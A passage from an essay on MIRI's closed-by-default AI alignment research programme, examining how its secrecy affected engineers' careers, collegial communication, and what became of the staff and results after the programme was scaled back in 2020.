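Steady funding can be much weaker evidence of good research than the approval of an independent expert, even one who is wrong fairly often. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a candidate thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the research is good, and that funding would hold up nine times in ten if it is good and eight times in ten if it is not. If funding holds up, the candidate should raise the estimate only to about 33 per cent. Now suppose that an independent expert reads the private work, and would approve of it eight times in ten if it is good and two times in ten if it is not. The expert's approval should raise the same 30 per cent estimate to about 63 per cent.

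An engineer thinking of leaving a job could learn from MIRI's finances that the institute would probably be able to pay salaries for the next year and a half. MIRI also used part of its 2017 surplus to recruit more widely, so donors helped pay to recruit engineers for research that neither group had seen. Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $7.7 million in April 2020, about eight months before MIRI reported that the programme had largely failed.

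## What the policy meant for researchers' careers

By the end of 2020, some people who had worked on the new research directions were leaving MIRI, and they could show a new employer very little of what they had done there.

Researchers usually build a reputation through published papers, which show what they can do, and citations, which show that other people found the work useful. Someone from the private programme could presumably tell an interviewer what Soares had told the public, but not which ideas had been their own or how far they had got with them. The programme's failure made this worse. Researchers can get some credit for publishing a careful negative result, but outsiders can't judge whether three years of secret, failed experiments were done well.

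References fill part of the gap. AI safety was a small field in 2020, and a recommendation from Soares would have counted for a lot at another safety group, though probably for less at a university or an ordinary software company. But even a generous referee has to be vague about secret work. When Soares wrote publicly about Jessica Taylor in 2021, he said he had found her contributions to MIRI valuable and named two. One was the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best. The other was a version of an idealized predictor that can reason about a world containing predictors like itself. He could be that specific because MIRI had published both.

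Researchers also need outside feedback to get better at their work. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, described a "somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive research. He thought the lack of outside feedback slowed such research significantly, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how secret work would ever do any good. The idea at MIRI was always that something would happen if the staff came up with a good enough result, but he never knew quite what.

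Demski lost his job when MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team. He asked readers to fund him directly, and one who had learned a lot from his writing over the years signed up and urged others to do the same. A programmer whose work had all stayed inside MIRI could not have made that appeal.

### Who could afford it

Edward Kmett gave up very little under the policy, but a new graduate could hardly have asked for the same terms. Haskell programmers already knew him for popularizing lenses, a tool for changing one part of a large data structure, and he maintained many of the libraries they relied on. When it announced his arrival, MIRI (2018) said that his research was independent of the new directions and outside its core focus. About 16 months after he joined, Kmett explained why he worked "around the edges". He said that some of the work he wanted to do did not seem suited to secrecy, because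 he needed much more outside feedback, and that other projects needed more time to mature. He also valued the freedom Soares gave him to choose his work, and joked that Soares could not have found a more effective way to leash him to the cause. He sometimes helped with private work when it came close to something he knew about.

Several other early recruits had careers to go back to. MIRI (2018) announced in September that it had hired Shlegeris, who had worked at PayPal as well as Triplebyte, and Ben Weinstein-Raun, who came from the self-driving car company Cruise. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the arrival of James Payor, who had spent three years at a software start-up and held a silver medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Commercial programmers can rarely show their old employers' code either, which is partly why software companies test applicants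 directly. An engineer who left MIRI for an ordinary programming job therefore probably lost little more than some time and salary.

It was different for anyone who wanted to stay in research, because even people who have done secret work use papers as a filter. Thomas Kwa was a junior researcher on a later private project at MIRI, which ran from 2022 to 2023. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), he said that for his next project he especially wanted to work with people who had a relevant doctorate or two papers at top machine-learning conferences. Someone who had joined MIRI in 2019 without a doctorate and worked only on the private programme would have had neither.

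The policy was therefore hardest on newcomers who, like Viktoriya, hoped to become researchers by first taking an engineering job. They could learn a lot from able colleagues, and some may have had no better way into the field, but they were risking their first few years of research.

Shlegeris avoided part of the problem because half his job was public. MIRI's review of 2020 lists papers and posts by several of its researchers. For Shlegeris, it lists a podcast interview and a talk at Stanford about his reasons for working on AI safety. He also met many programmers through the workshops, whereas an engineer who worked only on the private code would have made far fewer contacts.

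He knew that he might be backing the wrong approach. When he announced his Q&A in 2019, he asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half the "experts" would think their research direction misguided. He defended MIRI's gamble there, and he was also risking his own career on it, though he had a trade to return to if it failed.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Researchers who cannot publish depend heavily on colleagues to vouch for their work, so how much those colleagues know matters. According to *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor turned down a machine-learning job at Google to join MIRI for less money in 2015. She left in 2017, before Soares publicly explained the policy and before MIRI hired most of its engineers. She did some of what she considered her best research there, including work on logical induction, and it was public. People who joined two or three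 years after she did could not count on having similar public work to show when they left.

Taylor's recollection that researchers had to avoid asking about each other's projects started a long argument. One reader thought it "seems nuts" to keep secrets from colleagues who all understood the danger and needed to talk to each other to make progress. Others replied that such rules are routine in military and intelligence work, where people may not mention a project even to members of their own group who lack a valid need to know. One of them explained that the rules limit the damage when someone eventually slips up.

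Taylor accepted that some secrecy between colleagues could be reasonable, including about which secret projects existed. But this rule hid only who was working on a secret project, and knowing that was far too little to reveal an idea about AI. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying which one. This seems a good solution, because it gives away very little and leaves colleagues free to talk about everything else.

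The military comparison is less reassuring about careers than about security. A reader who had done classified work at an American company recalled that losing a security clearance would have hurt their job prospects. Other employers recognize a clearance, which helps people move from one secret job to the next, but MIRI's engineers had no similar credential.

Soares remembered events differently. In his account, various researchers wanted to do closed research, then argued at length about what each project could keep private, including who was working on it. He told them to come to him if they were having trouble, because he wanted them to stop arguing and get back to work. He thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experience as she remembered it, but that she had misunderstood several conversations and that the two of them had regularly miscommunicated in the period before she left.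 Taylor answered that she had heard the rule from leadership at a meeting. She had complained about it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered it.

Some such instruction most likely existed in 2017, perhaps briefly, and began as an attempt to settle a tiresome argument. The exchange does not establish that it still applied to the engineers who came later. In the conversation with Kwa, however, an interviewer described past MIRI employees complaining about something similar, a structure like that of the Manhattan Project, in which people work on one piece without knowing enough to put together the whole. Kwa had heard such complaints too, though his own team did not work that way. This is hearsay, and neither gave dates. If it was true of the engineers on the private programme, some could not have explained their work to a new employer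 even with MIRI's permission, because they did not know what it was for.

In a follow-up post, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor added that MIRI's security practices hid the information needed to judge whether those practices were necessary. If Taylor is right, some of the staff lacked this information, as outsiders always had, and could not tell whether they were giving up publications for a good reason.

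### How the programme ended

In December 2020, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote that the year had brought "limited progress" in the research MIRI's leaders had previously been most excited about. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said "we've made less concrete progress than we expected" on the new research. MIRI announced that it was therefore scaling the work back and looking for approaches with better odds of solving the alignment problem.

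According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because progress was too slow. They thought alignment research had a deadline, and that a project that would miss it was worth giving up even if it might have succeeded eventually. Many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. Some stayed to try to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments.

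The update also said that many researchers had lived and worked together in fairly rural places during the pandemic, where they got feedback faster and ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most. This led to more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the move away from the programme. MIRI presented this as a success for the new living arrangements, which it may have been. It also suggests that the researchers had been getting feedback too slowly before, even from each other, and that recruits spent longer on the programme as a result.

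MIRI did not quite close the programme in that announcement, but Anna Salamon was blunter in October 2021. The AIRCS workshops had been MIRI's main method of recruiting engineers. Salamon said that MIRI had covered their direct expenses and lent researchers to help run them in order to recruit for specific research programmes, and that "those research programs have been discontinued". This was the main reason the workshops had not resumed once vaccines were available.

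### Where the people and the results went

Shlegeris left around the time the programme wound down. In early 2021 Salamon said he mostly no longer worked at MIRI but still did some contracting, which she thought included handling job applications. In mid-2021 he and several others dropped another project and turned to experiments on AI safety. Their group became Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose researchers went on to publish their work. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, 2026), he recalled that by then MIRI had "kind of given up on" the big thing he had been working on. He did not say what had gone wrong with it or whether he had been right to join.

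Shlegeris was more forthcoming about Redwood's first paper. He said that in hindsight the group should have assumed it would be bad at writing its first machine-learning paper of that kind, and started with a month-long project that produced something tangible. People who take a conventional route into research often learn to write papers as students, by working on small ones that don't matter much. Shlegeris might have lacked that practice wherever he had worked before Redwood, but a private programme was a poor place to get it.

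Kmett later became head of software at Groq, a company that makes chips for running AI. Both men did well, but they are weak evidence of how everyone else fared, because their reputations did not depend on the private research. Those reputations also make it easy to find out what they did next. MIRI did not say how many people left in 2020, who they were or where they went, and a young engineer who struggled to find another research job would probably have left no public trace.

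The results are even harder to find. At the end of 2020 MIRI said that most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default, and that its public work was generally unrepresentative of the whole. It thought it might use some theories and insights from the failed programme in future plans, in a different form. There is no public sign that it has since released the programme's technical results. Soares still had some hope for the theory and had earlier worried about capabilities insights, which may explain why. But MIRI could have protected the ideas and still agreed with each departing engineer on a short public description of what they had built and how well they had done it.

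Years later, a reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* suggested that even for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could say how many hours it had spent on them, what class of project they were and whether they were still running. Someone who worked at MIRI replied that it had adopted closed-by-default research for fear of speeding up AI, but that this was not why it published no exhaustive list of outputs and budgets. The distinction is reasonable, but former staff would have benefited from such a list whatever the reason for its absence.

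Secrecy continued to affect newer researchers. Members of Kwa's team needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the project. They could share their own ideas freely, but because the project was meant to help them absorb Soares's way of thinking, they first had to work out which ideas were whose. Kwa said that this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything and that the team had been too cautious. They eventually talked to Shlegeris, who had left MIRI some time before, and he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. A teammate disagreed somewhat with Kwa's gloomy account of the project, and Kwa himself thought he had learned to think more concretely about cognition.

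By 2026 MIRI was dividing most of its effort between communications and technical research on AI governance. Peter Barnett, who had been on Kwa's team, now worked on governance there and announced a paid eight-week fellowship for that year. Fellows would choose a project from the team's list or design their own, and MIRI would use the fellowship partly to find full-time staff.
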